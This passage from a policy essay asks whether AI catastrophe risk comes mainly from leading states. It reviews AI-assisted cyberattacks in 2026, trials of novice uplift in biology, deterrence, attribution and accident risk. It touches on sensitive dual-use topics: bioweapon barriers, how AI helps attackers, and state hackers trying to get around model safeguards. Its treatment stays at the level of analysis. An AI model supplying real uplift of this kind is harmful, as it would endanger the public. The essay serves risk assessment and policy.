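| State programme without AI | 90% | 50% | 80% | 36% |
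| State programme with AI | 95% | 50% | 80% | 38% |

AI quadruples the novices' chance of success, from 0.05 to 0.2 percent. Even a perfect plan would only raise it to 0.25 percent, because the laboratory work is their main obstacle. The state could already plan well, so its chance rises much less in proportion. It still rises by two percentage points, compared with 0.15 for the novices, but this matters only if the state attempts the attack.

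States also have other ways to cause mass harm. Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, so AI adds little to the worst harm either could cause deliberately. It could add more for Iran, which isn't known to have nuclear weapons. AI might also make attacks cheaper or easier to deny for any of these governments. A small group usually starts without laboratories, professional hackers or missiles, so the same model could add far more to the worst harm the group could cause.

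### What AI added to cyberattacks in 2026

Hacking provides the best evidence on uplift, because attackers already use AI for it and security agencies investigate the results.

State-backed hackers got little from AI at first. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* reports that in early 2025, groups linked to Russia, Iran, North Korea and China used models to fix code and research software flaws, but mostly failed to get around the models' safeguards or find new kinds of attack.

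By May 2026 some criminals had gone further. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first "zero-day" exploit that the group believes attackers developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. This one let an attacker skip the second login step on a popular tool for managing computers, and the criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. The investigators suspected AI partly because its code included textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. But the exploit only worked with a valid username and password, and Google may have stopped the criminals before they used it.

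In June, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) paired this forecast with conventional advice: installing fixes faster, replacing unsupported systems and limiting who has access to important ones.

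Google reported in September that AI was letting attackers with few resources work on a scale more typical of state-backed groups. The example in SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* is TeamPCP, a criminal group that used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours.

Another tool, the open-source program ARTEX, automates almost the whole attack by directing a language model from the first scan of a target to the theft of its data. In a November alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI said that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against banks, hospitals, energy companies and others. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole personal data on about 67,000 people from financial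 institutions. The developer took ARTEX offline in October, but other people had already copied it, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet.

If each of those 1,600 installations attempted one intrusion every three hours, the total would be about 12,800 a day, more than any team of human hackers could attempt. The real number is unknown and could be much lower, because three hours was among the fastest times and some of the installations may belong to people testing their own defences.

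Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined tools like ARTEX with cheap open models, or with access to closed models from illegal resellers. They therefore didn't need a frontier model of their own. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than those of human hackers without such tools, but they exploited no new kind of weakness. The agency said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also found the attacks easy to detect because they generate so much traffic, though it warned that later tools might be quieter.

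The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex operations, while the NCSC says such tools give the typical attacker nothing new. The agencies probably have different people in mind. Such tools make an experienced criminal faster, but they also let a beginner do things that used to take years to learn.

Three weeks before the NCSC reported its marked rise, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come. Software companies were then finding far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The marked rise doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the agency's examples were forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs, which an attacker can use without any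 new software flaw.

The FBI broadened its warning on 5 December, describing ARTEX as one example of a shift towards largely automated attacks in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. Attackers had used AI against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world since at least October. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that attackers often combine several small mistakes in a system's settings to take control of the whole system. The FBI wants organisations to isolate compromised systems automatically and have staff review the decision afterwards, because the attacks move faster than people can respond.

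### Iran, North Korea and Russia

Google has published the most detail on how state-backed groups use AI.

| Country linked to the group | What the group used AI for | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Finding email addresses, researching targets and translating deceptive messages | SecurityWeek |
| North Korea | Analysing known software flaws and checking exploits with thousands of repetitive prompts | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
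| North Korea | Many stages of stealing cryptocurrency | SecurityWeek |
| Russia | Filling malware with harmless code to hide its purpose, for attacks on Ukrainian organisations | Google Threat Intelligence Group |

These groups mostly used AI to do familiar work faster. One piece of malware used against Ukraine checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, apparently just to look like ordinary administrative software. The North Korean work on exploits may matter more, because Google's analysts think it gives the group more working exploits than it could practically manage without AI. This fits the NCSC's judgement in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

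Google probably misses the most advanced uses. Its analysts learn about these groups largely from activity on Google's Gemini model and from investigating break-ins. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own servers leaves no trace in Gemini's records. Investigators who later find its malware may not be able to tell that AI helped write it.

The FBI's December warning doesn't show how much states are doing either. It didn't identify the attackers or the American agencies they had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI had earlier said that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX.

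### How close the cyberattacks came to catastrophe

None of these attacks came close to killing large numbers of people or disabling a society for a long time. The harms the agencies described were mainly stolen data, stolen money and unauthorised access. Widespread technology outages hit the United States in November, but officials blamed most of them on technical faults, according to Skinner. The Department of Agriculture did report a security incident.

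Attacking a shared supplier is one way to cause much wider damage. In one ARTEX campaign, attackers compromised part of the supply chain of ConnectWise, a cloud backup provider, and then tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 customer organisations. An attacker who could destroy the backups and working systems of thousands of organisations at once would do far more harm than one who only copied their files. The FBI's alert mentions attempted sign-ins but no such destruction.

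Gaining access is also only the first step in an attack on essential services. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine without modern AI, and the power companies restored it within hours. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would have to disable many such companies at once and stop them from recovering for weeks. That would require understanding each company's equipment, staying hidden until everything was ready, and probably damaging machines that take a long time to replace. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which the United States blamed on North Korea and Russia respectively, spread around the world in 2017 but fell well short of a catastrophe on this scale.

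However, much of this work happens on a computer. A better model could help an attacker study the equipment, hide from defenders and prepare thousands of attacks at once. AI could therefore remove several bottlenecks in hacking without any new laboratory or factory. The NCSC said on 1 December that AI had taken "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). It was responding to the two OpenAI models that had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. If open-weight models catch up with them in 2027, as AISI thinks likely, far more attackers will have that ability.

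Defenders may fall behind attackers at first. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences aren't reliable enough yet. The agency has also forecast AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief*, 2026). Such an attack could be serious but not catastrophic.

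Hacking ability no longer limits most attackers very much when they want to steal or extort money. Their targets' security limits them more, and many targets are poorly protected. For attacks that would disable a whole society, ability still seems to be the main limit on criminals, and probably on Iran and North Korea. Russia may be closer to having that ability because it already has hackers with experience of attacking power grids. Premise 3 therefore holds for a cyber catastrophe at present, but better models alone could allow these countries to overturn it within a few years.

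### Whether AI helps novices in biology

Biology is different because an attacker has to make something physical. Two trials published in February 2026 measured how much AI helps beginners, one in a laboratory and the other on computers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the laboratory trial, in which researchers randomly divided 153 people with little relevant experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use AI models, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and attempt five tasks that together stood in for a more complex piece of biological work.

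Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the main workflow, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. But because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial could also have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6 to 12 percent, a trial of this size would have failed to detect it about three times out of four.

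The results for individual tasks were a little more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five, including one where it succeeded 69 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the internet group. Across the tasks combined, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation, but this trial isn't enough to establish it.

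The other trial found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026), beginners worked on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that had expert results, beginners with AI beat experts who used only the internet. The models often did better alone than beginners did using them, so the beginners weren't getting all the help the models could give.

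The most natural explanation for the two results is that AI is much better at supplying knowledge than hands-on skill. This resembles the invented example, in which AI made the novices' planning four times as likely to succeed but left their laboratory work unchanged. But the trials used different people and tasks, and accuracy on a set of problems isn't the same as success in planning a real attack.

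The laboratory trial was easier than a real attack in one important way, because participants worked in an equipped laboratory and didn't have to hide. An attacker would have to acquire premises and materials without anyone noticing. The trial was harder in other ways, because participants had a fixed schedule of sessions, whereas a determined group might practise for years or recruit someone with experience.

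Both trials are also old by the standards of AI. The laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025, and models have since become far more capable. The trial is good evidence that the models of that time didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

### What past weapons programmes found difficult

The history of biological weapons also suggests that information was rarely the main obstacle. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, compares several state programmes with that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. It argues that success depended on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn from practice and experienced colleagues and can't fully write down. Success also depended on organisation, because scientists had to cooperate for years and pass on what they learned,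 and secrecy made both harder.

Aum Shinrikyo had a great deal of money and several trained scientists, and it spent years in the early 1990s trying to make biological weapons, but its biological attacks caused no known deaths. The cult then turned to a chemical weapon and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Soviet Union did develop biological weapons on a large scale, but its programme employed tens of thousands of people and ran for decades.

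The 2001 anthrax attacks show how much an attacker's existing skills and resources matter. Someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, he carried out the attack alone, but he had spent his career acquiring the skill and already had access to a suitable laboratory.

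The known cases are too few to show how often a well-run group would fail. Aum's leaders were erratic, and a more disciplined group with the same money might have done better. Researchers also know little about programmes that stayed secret.

### How AI could weaken these obstacles

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wrote before language models existed, and AI could now supply some of what she found missing. Unlike a textbook, a model can respond to the details of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong and what to check next, which is part of what an experienced colleague does. In the laboratory trial, participants with AI probably got further through the intermediate steps, though hardly anyone completed the whole workflow.

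AI could also make organisation easier. If one model can answer questions that once required several specialists, a group can be smaller, with fewer people who might talk to the police. But a model can't do the physical work or provide materials. It may also make mistakes that a beginner doesn't notice.

People with some training may therefore gain more from AI than beginners do. In the invented example, suppose trained biologists have a 50 percent chance of succeeding at planning, 10 percent at laboratory work and 40 percent at delivery, for an overall chance of 2 percent. If AI raises their chance to 90 percent at planning and 20 percent at laboratory work, the overall chance becomes 7.2 percent. That increase of 5.2 percentage points is larger than for either the novices or the state programme. Whether AI helps trained people this much in a laboratory is unknown, because both trials measured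 its effect on beginners.

### States that may already have biological weapons

Some governments started with far more than the participants in either trial did. In its 2024 report on arms-control compliance, the US State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. It also judged that Iran had not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes. All three countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

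These are the judgements of a rival government, and Russia denies having a programme. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, but inspectors found none after the invasion. The assessments of Russia and North Korea could be wrong too, although Russia at least inherited experience and facilities from the Soviet programme.

If the assessments are right, Russia and North Korea don't need AI to obtain a biological weapon. AI could still speed up their research or help them develop something worse, but part of the danger would exist without AI. This partly supports the marginality claim, which concerns only what these states add to AI risk. Iran may be more like the trained group in the example, with capable scientists but less experience making such weapons, so AI could make a larger difference there.

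Faster research could also raise the risk of an accident. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. A programme that uses AI to attempt more experiments, or more ambitious ones, has more opportunities for such a leak. A contagious agent could spread much further than anthrax, which rarely passes from one person to another.

A lack of capability, mostly practical capability, is therefore still the main limit on beginners who want to make a biological weapon. It limits trained groups less, and nobody has measured how much AI weakens that limit further. It hardly limits a state with an existing programme, so the first half of premise 3 fails for such states. If one of them refrains from a biological attack, it is more likely to be unwilling than unable.

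## Whether fear of retaliation restrains weaker governments

The second half of premise 3 is that states far from the frontier lack the will to cause a catastrophe. People who believe this usually say that such governments fear retaliation. The argument has four steps:

1. The government values its own survival above everything else.
2. The victims would trace a catastrophic attack to it.
3. They would then destroy it.
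4. Its leader controls what people do in the state's name.

If all four are true, a catastrophic attack would lead to the government's own destruction, so it will neither order one nor let anyone else carry one out. Governments have another reason to avoid using contagious diseases, because a pandemic would also strike the country that started it, and a poor country might have fewer vaccines and hospital beds than its enemies.

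Iraq's behaviour under Saddam Hussein fits this argument well. In the 1980s his forces used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians, who couldn't retaliate on the same scale. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had bombs and missile warheads filled with anthrax and botulinum toxin. It didn't use them against a coalition led by the United States, which had threatened severe consequences. But the coalition never marched on Baghdad, so Saddam didn't have to choose between using these weapons and losing power.

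### Leaders who expect to fall

A leader in that position may take risks that a secure leader would refuse. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke called this "gambling for resurrection" in a 1994 paper. A leader who expects to lose office after a failed war has little to lose by fighting on, even if the chance of victory is small. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans argues that the danger is greatest when leaders expect prison, exile or death even after a modest defeat. One of his cases is Germany in the First World War, which turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 and brought the United States into the war.

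Some invented numbers show how this affects deterrence. Let *b* be the chance that a government survives the dangers it already faces if it attacks, *t* the chance that the victims trace the attack, and *r* the chance that a traced attack brings the government down. Its chance of survival after attacking is then

*b × (1 − t × r)*

Suppose *r* is 90 percent. A secure government has a 95 percent chance of survival if it does nothing, and attacking an enemy raises that chance only slightly, so *b* is 97 percent. A desperate government has a 10 percent chance if it does nothing, but a successful attack might force its enemy to make peace, so *b* is 50 percent.

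| Chance of survival | No attack | Attack, 80% likely to be traced | Attack, 40% likely to be traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure government | 95% | 27% | 62% |
| Desperate government | 10% | 14% | 32% |

On these numbers, whether fear of retaliation deters a government depends more on how close it is to falling than on how well it can hide its role. The secure government has good reason to refrain even if AI halves the chance of tracing the attack, while the desperate one has a reason to attack even if investigators would probably identify it.

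The argument's weak point is its assumption that an attack could save a desperate government. A pandemic would be a poor way to stop an invasion, because it takes weeks to spread and nobody can call it off. Threatening to start one might work better, but the government would have to reveal itself to make the threat. A leader who has given up on survival might also want revenge, and no threat of retaliation would deter such a leader.

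### Tracing the attack

AI could make attacks harder to trace. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a break-in at Taiwanese government agencies in July 2026. Up to eight AI agents worked for four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream, which investigated, couldn't tell which model the attackers had used. Lee adds that the companies behind Chinese models don't report criminal misuse of them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI do.

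However, knowing which model was used wouldn't identify the attacker if thousands of people can download it. Investigators also look at the servers an attacker used, the choice of targets and similarities with earlier attacks, and they may have spies or intercepted messages. France took about a month to blame Iran for sabotaging refrigerators in October 2026. According to *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026), its evidence included traces of Farsi text, along with tools and servers the hackers had used to study other industrial equipment.

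A language model could easily remove the Farsi text, or add some to an attack from another country. Russian military hackers planted false clues without AI when they disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics with malware made to look North Korean. When hackers attacked water systems in Minnesota in July 2026, American officials suspected Iran but warned that someone might be posing as Iranian to raise tensions. Former intelligence officials thought an impostor was unlikely (Society of Environmental Journalists' *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems* (2026)).

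Retaliation also requires leaders to believe their investigators. *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems* (Schneier, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the suspicion that Iran was responsible and blamed Minnesota, calling its officials "grossly incompetent". A president would be under far more pressure to respond to an attack that killed thousands of people than to a few broken pumps, and might act on weaker evidence. That might deter a government from attacking, but it would also raise the risk that a false clue leads to retaliation against the wrong country.

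Tracing a biological attack could be much harder, since investigators would first have to establish that the outbreak wasn't natural. Scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid-19.

### Whether a traced attack would end the government

So far, governments have rarely been punished severely for cyberattacks. France summoned Iran's ambassador over the refrigerators, said it would seek European sanctions and opened a criminal investigation. The United States responded to large North Korean and Russian attacks in 2017 with sanctions and criminal charges. None of those attacks was a catastrophe, so these responses are weak evidence of how states would respond to one. But a government that has got away with several smaller attacks may underestimate the response to a larger one.

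Nuclear weapons make retaliation less certain still. Nobody could overthrow the government of Russia or North Korea by force without risking a nuclear war. If the chance that a traced attack ends the secure government drops from 90 to 20 percent, its chance of surviving after it launches an attack rises from 27 to 81 percent. It would still be safer not to attack, but its fall is no longer likely if it does. Deterrence may therefore be weakest against the two states that American officials think already have biological weapons programmes. Iran isn't known to have nuclear weapons, so it has more to fear from retaliation.

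### Proxies and hired hackers

A government can be cautious while people who work for it are not. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* describes a mixture of state agencies, private companies, criminals and politically motivated hackers whom Iran uses partly because it can deny responsibility for what they do. Outsiders who study these groups disagree about who runs them. The US Justice Department says Iran's intelligence ministry operates the hacking group Handala, whereas The Cipher Brief links the group to the Revolutionary Guards, a separate military force.

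The groups may be less independent than they look. CyberScoop reports that researchers analysed 250,000 messages from more than 178 Iranian proxy and hacktivist groups during Iran's twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025. They found considerable coordination in a response that had seemed disjointed. Still, groups that coordinate with a government can act without waiting for its permission.

Pro-Russian hacktivists are a more worrying example. Australian and allied agencies warned in December 2025 that these groups were breaking into the controls of water, food and energy facilities with basic methods, and that they showed "a lack of consideration for human safety" (Moore (2025), in *Russian ‘hacktivists’ damage critical infrastructure operating tech*). The groups hadn't injured anyone by then. A government that expects to take the blame has a reason to restrain such groups, but it can do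 so only if it knows what they are planning.

### What Iran did in the 2026 war

The war on Iran is the best recent test of how a government behaves when its survival is in danger. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began air strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials. American aims included regime change.

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and allies in the region. It also blocked most trade through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record and raised prices around the world. Fear of retaliation didn't stop it from harming countries that had no part in the war.

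Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark Amid US, Israeli Military Strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's hackers had played no meaningful role by 2 March. They were more likely unable to attack than holding back. Iran's internet traffic had fallen to about 1 percent of normal, and Israel had reportedly bombed the country's cyberwarfare headquarters. CSIS adds that powerful cyberattacks take months to prepare, so missiles were quicker and easier to use.

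The attacks grew more ambitious as the war went on.

| Month in 2026 | Target | Effect | Who blames Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment | Nearly 80,000 devices wiped | US Justice Department |
| July | Water systems in at least seven US states | Mostly brief disruptions | US intelligence agencies, provisionally |
| July | A small British power plant | Shut for four days | Press reports, but not the British government |
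| October | Refrigeration at about 700 French food shops | Spoiled food and at least 15 fires | French government |

The attack on Stryker disrupted the company's computer systems for two to three weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). The water attacks affected many more places but did less damage in each. In the small town of Braham, Minnesota, a pump at the treatment plant stopped working, and residents used stored water while workers restarted the plant. The hackers had looked for equipment exposed to the internet, some of it still using the manufacturer's default password. Even so, the head of the industrial security company Dragos couldn't recall another case of "this many targets at once with operational impact" (McLaughlin, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran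 war?*, 2026).

A second wave of refrigerator attacks, in early November, hit businesses in at least 11 European countries and three sites of France's national blood service. The French report that blamed Iran for the October attacks didn't cover this wave. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reports that by the end of November, the group France had blamed was sabotaging computers used for safety processes at American and British water and energy utilities. When the same group broke into a Pennsylvania water facility in 2023, it made machines display anti-Israel messages but caused no major disruption.

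Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) concluded that AI seems to have helped Iran but not to have changed what it was trying to do. The report was published in July, before most of the attacks on utilities and shops. In August, American agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-written programs against a common type of Siemens industrial controller (Greig, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, 2026). The agencies didn't name Iran.

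None of the reported cyberattacks killed large numbers of people, and there is no public evidence that Iran used or tried to use a biological weapon. A supporter of premise 3 can point out that Iran's government stopped well short of catastrophe even while at war with two much stronger enemies that had just killed its leader.

That is some evidence for restraint, but there are at least three other explanations. Iran may have been unable to do anything worse, since its hackers mostly attacked poorly protected targets. It also had less need to, because blocking the strait put far more pressure on its enemies than any cyberattack could. Finally, its government may never have expected to fall. It replaced Khamenei with his son and signed a short-lived agreement to end the war in June, so perhaps it was never desperate enough to gamble.

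The war is better evidence about smaller attacks. Threats didn't deter Iran from those, perhaps because its enemies were already bombing it and had fewer punishments left to threaten. Iran was also willing to tamper with safety equipment, which suggests that it accepts some risk of killing people. If better models had let it use the same access to cut off water or electricity for months, it might not have held back.

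### WannaCry and NotPetya

Deterrence works by changing what governments choose to do, so it does much less to prevent accidents. Two cyberattacks in 2017 probably did far more damage than the attackers intended.

WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment. It could also copy itself between computers without anyone clicking on anything. It began spreading on 12 May 2017 and within days had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it led hospitals and clinics to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide cost run from $4 billion to $8 billion. The spread slowed within hours because a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address he found in the code, which happened to work as an off switch.

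The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the WannaCry ransomware attack. If the aim was money, the attack failed, earning only about $140,000 in its first months. The attackers also had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid. Some researchers therefore suspect that they released the ransomware by mistake or before it was ready, but this is unconfirmed.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used for filing taxes. It looked like ransomware, but victims couldn't recover their files even if they paid. It spread from the Ukrainian offices of multinational companies through their internal networks to the rest of the world. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers and lost up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage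 at $10 billion. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft.

Russia meant to harm Ukraine, so NotPetya was misuse there. The damage elsewhere was closer to an accident, though a foreseeable one, because the program spread by itself with no effective limit on where it could go. A government that fears punishment might take more care. But the United States and Britain didn't publicly blame Russia until February 2018, almost eight months after the attack, and the sanctions that followed were mild compared with the damage.

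WannaCry and NotPetya both spread using EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. A defender of the marginality claim could cite this as a good example of why governance effort should go to the leading states. North Korea didn't have to find the flaw, and if the United States had guarded its tool better, there might have been no WannaCry. The same reasoning applies to guarding the weights of a dangerous AI model.

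But the leak shut hospitals only after North Korea turned the tool into a program that spread by itself, less than a month after the Shadow Brokers published it. Many organisations hadn't installed the fix Microsoft released in March. Better security at the agency could have prevented much of the harm, but so could more care in North Korea or faster updates in English hospitals, neither of which was up to a leading state.

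### Whether less careful states cause more accidents

The expected number of accidents is the number of risky operations multiplied by the chance that each one goes wrong. Leading states use AI far more, so they could cause most of the accidents even if they are more careful.

Suppose the leading states carry out 10,000 operations a year that could cause a disaster, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so. Other states carry out 500, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The leaders would then cause an average of 0.1 disasters a year and the others 0.05. The other states would account for a third of the risk with less than 5 percent of the operations. To match the leaders' total risk, their operations would each have to be 20 times as risky as the leaders', rather than ten times.

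Nobody knows the real numbers, but past accidents suggest how much scale matters. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, many more than WannaCry infected. The company had no hostile intent and far better engineers than most governments could hire. Its mistake did so much damage because so many organisations used its product. A mistake in a widely used American AI model could spread in the same way, and no model made in Russia, Iran or North Korea is nearly as widely used.

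Covert attacks are different because a state doesn't need many customers to release malware. How careful its makers are matters a great deal. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and then escaped onto about 100,000 computers. It did little harm to most of them because it attacked only a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. Its makers had also set a date after which it would stop spreading. NotPetya's Russian makers had the skill to add similar limits but evidently didn't think it worth the trouble. Two cases can't establish that Russia is usually less careful, but they suggest that carelessness can matter more than lack of skill.

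A lack of skill can be dangerous too. In 2017 hackers broke into the safety system that protected a Saudi petrochemical plant from explosions and toxic gas leaks. The US government later linked the malware to a Russian research institute. The hackers apparently made a mistake, and the system shut the plant down safely. A different mistake could have left the plant running with no protection. Hackers now tampering with safety computers at water and energy utilities are taking similar risks, and AI lets people write attacks on equipment they don't understand.

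Secrecy makes it harder to learn from mistakes. The Soviet government blamed the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Democracies also hide embarrassing accidents, particularly military ones, but journalists, courts and legislators are more likely to expose them there. China, one of the two leading states in AI, has fewer of these checks, so being at the frontier doesn't guarantee openness.

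The leading states therefore probably cause most of the accident risk from widely used AI systems. States with weaker safeguards may cause a much larger share of the risk from covert cyberattacks and secret weapons research, where a small programme can do worldwide damage. War may increase that share. CSIS notes that Iran's decentralised command lets its hackers make more of their own decisions, and hackers working under air strikes probably have little time to test what they release.

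## How risk grows with the number of actors

The diffusion argument holds that the total risk of a catastrophe can be large even if each government or group is unlikely to cause one, because small chances can add up when enough actors have the capability. A short formula shows how quickly the risk grows with the number of actors.

### The formula

Suppose *n* actors each have the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and none of them affects the others. Each gets through the year without causing one with probability 1 − *p*. All of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

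*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

The chances in this table are purely illustrative.

| Actors | Yearly chance for each | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leaders | 1% | 2.0% | 18% |
| Twenty others | 0.05% | 1.0% | 10% |
| A hundred others | 0.05% | 4.9% | 39% |

If each of the two leading actors is 20 times as dangerous as each of the others, about 40 others pose as much risk as the two leaders combined. For *n* actors that each have a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about *n* × *p* as long as it is small, so doubling the number of actors raises it about as much as doubling the danger from each.

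The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied the same formula to technologies that would let a single actor end civilisation. The median time until someone does so is about 0.7/(*n* × *p*) years. If 3,000 biologists each had a one-in-a-million chance each year of doing it, the median would be 231 years. With 30,000 biologists, it would be 23 years.

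In a later essay, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos concludes almost the reverse of the marginality claim. If 3,000 people can already end civilisation, an equally dangerous superintelligent machine is just the 3,001st actor and shortens civilisation's median lifespan by only 28 days. But this assumes that thousands of people already have that power and that the machine is no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos considers a machine with a 5 percent yearly chance of ending civilisation, which by his method is as dangerous as 50,000 biologists. Such a machine would account for most of the risk in a world with 3,000 dangerous biologists.

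### Actors who differ

The same method works for any group of actors who are not equally dangerous. An actor three times as dangerous as a typical one counts as three actors. An actor who is certain to attack and certain to succeed makes the total risk 100 percent, however careful everyone else is.

A few actors can account for almost all the risk. Suppose that two of twenty actors each have a 0.49 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other eighteen each have a 0.001 percent chance. The total risk is about 1 percent, and the two account for 98 percent of it. Persuading the eighteen to behave better would barely reduce the total. But if nobody can tell which two are dangerous, a safeguard has to cover all twenty.

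Which actors are counted also matters. Sotos includes only those who can both make a weapon and deliver it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. A model mostly supplies skill and knowledge, so a hundred groups that have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro are not equal threats, and most of them may add almost nothing to the risk of a biological attack.

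### Shared causes

The formula also assumes that actors are independent, but a war or the release of a new model could make many of them more dangerous at once.

Suppose the hundred others pose no danger in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth there is a major war and each has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The average chance for each is still 0.05 percent a year. The average yearly risk of at least one catastrophe falls from 4.9 to 3.9 percent, because catastrophes are more likely to happen in the same year. But the chance of two or more in a year rises from about 0.1 to 0.9 percent. Two catastrophes in the same year could be much worse than two in different years, since hospitals overwhelmed by one attack can't deal with another.

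One attack can also make others more likely by giving people the idea. Unlike the war example, this raises the average chance of an attack instead of just shifting risk from one year to another.

The other states can also make the leaders more dangerous. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) concludes that, as AI advances, more civil wars, proxy wars and other wars without direct fighting between great powers would probably make a great-power war more likely. If such wars raised each leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 to 1.2 percent, the extra risk would equal that from eight more of the other states. This comparison depends on an invented figure, because the paper judges only the direction of the effect. The paper also notes that no Cold War proxy conflict led to a direct war between the superpowers, although some crises came close.

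Risks that share a cause are easy to double count. Kempkey and colleagues describe the spread of AI as contributing to both arms races and terrorism, so they warn against treating the two as independent. A shared cause can also allow one action to reduce several risks. For example, a company's decision not to publish a model protects against every group waiting to use it.

### Severity and frequency

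A catastrophe that kills a million people counts the same in the formula as one that kills a billion. Risk analysts get around this by estimating expected harm, which Kempkey and her co-authors calculate for terrorism as

*attempts per year × chance of success × harm from each success*

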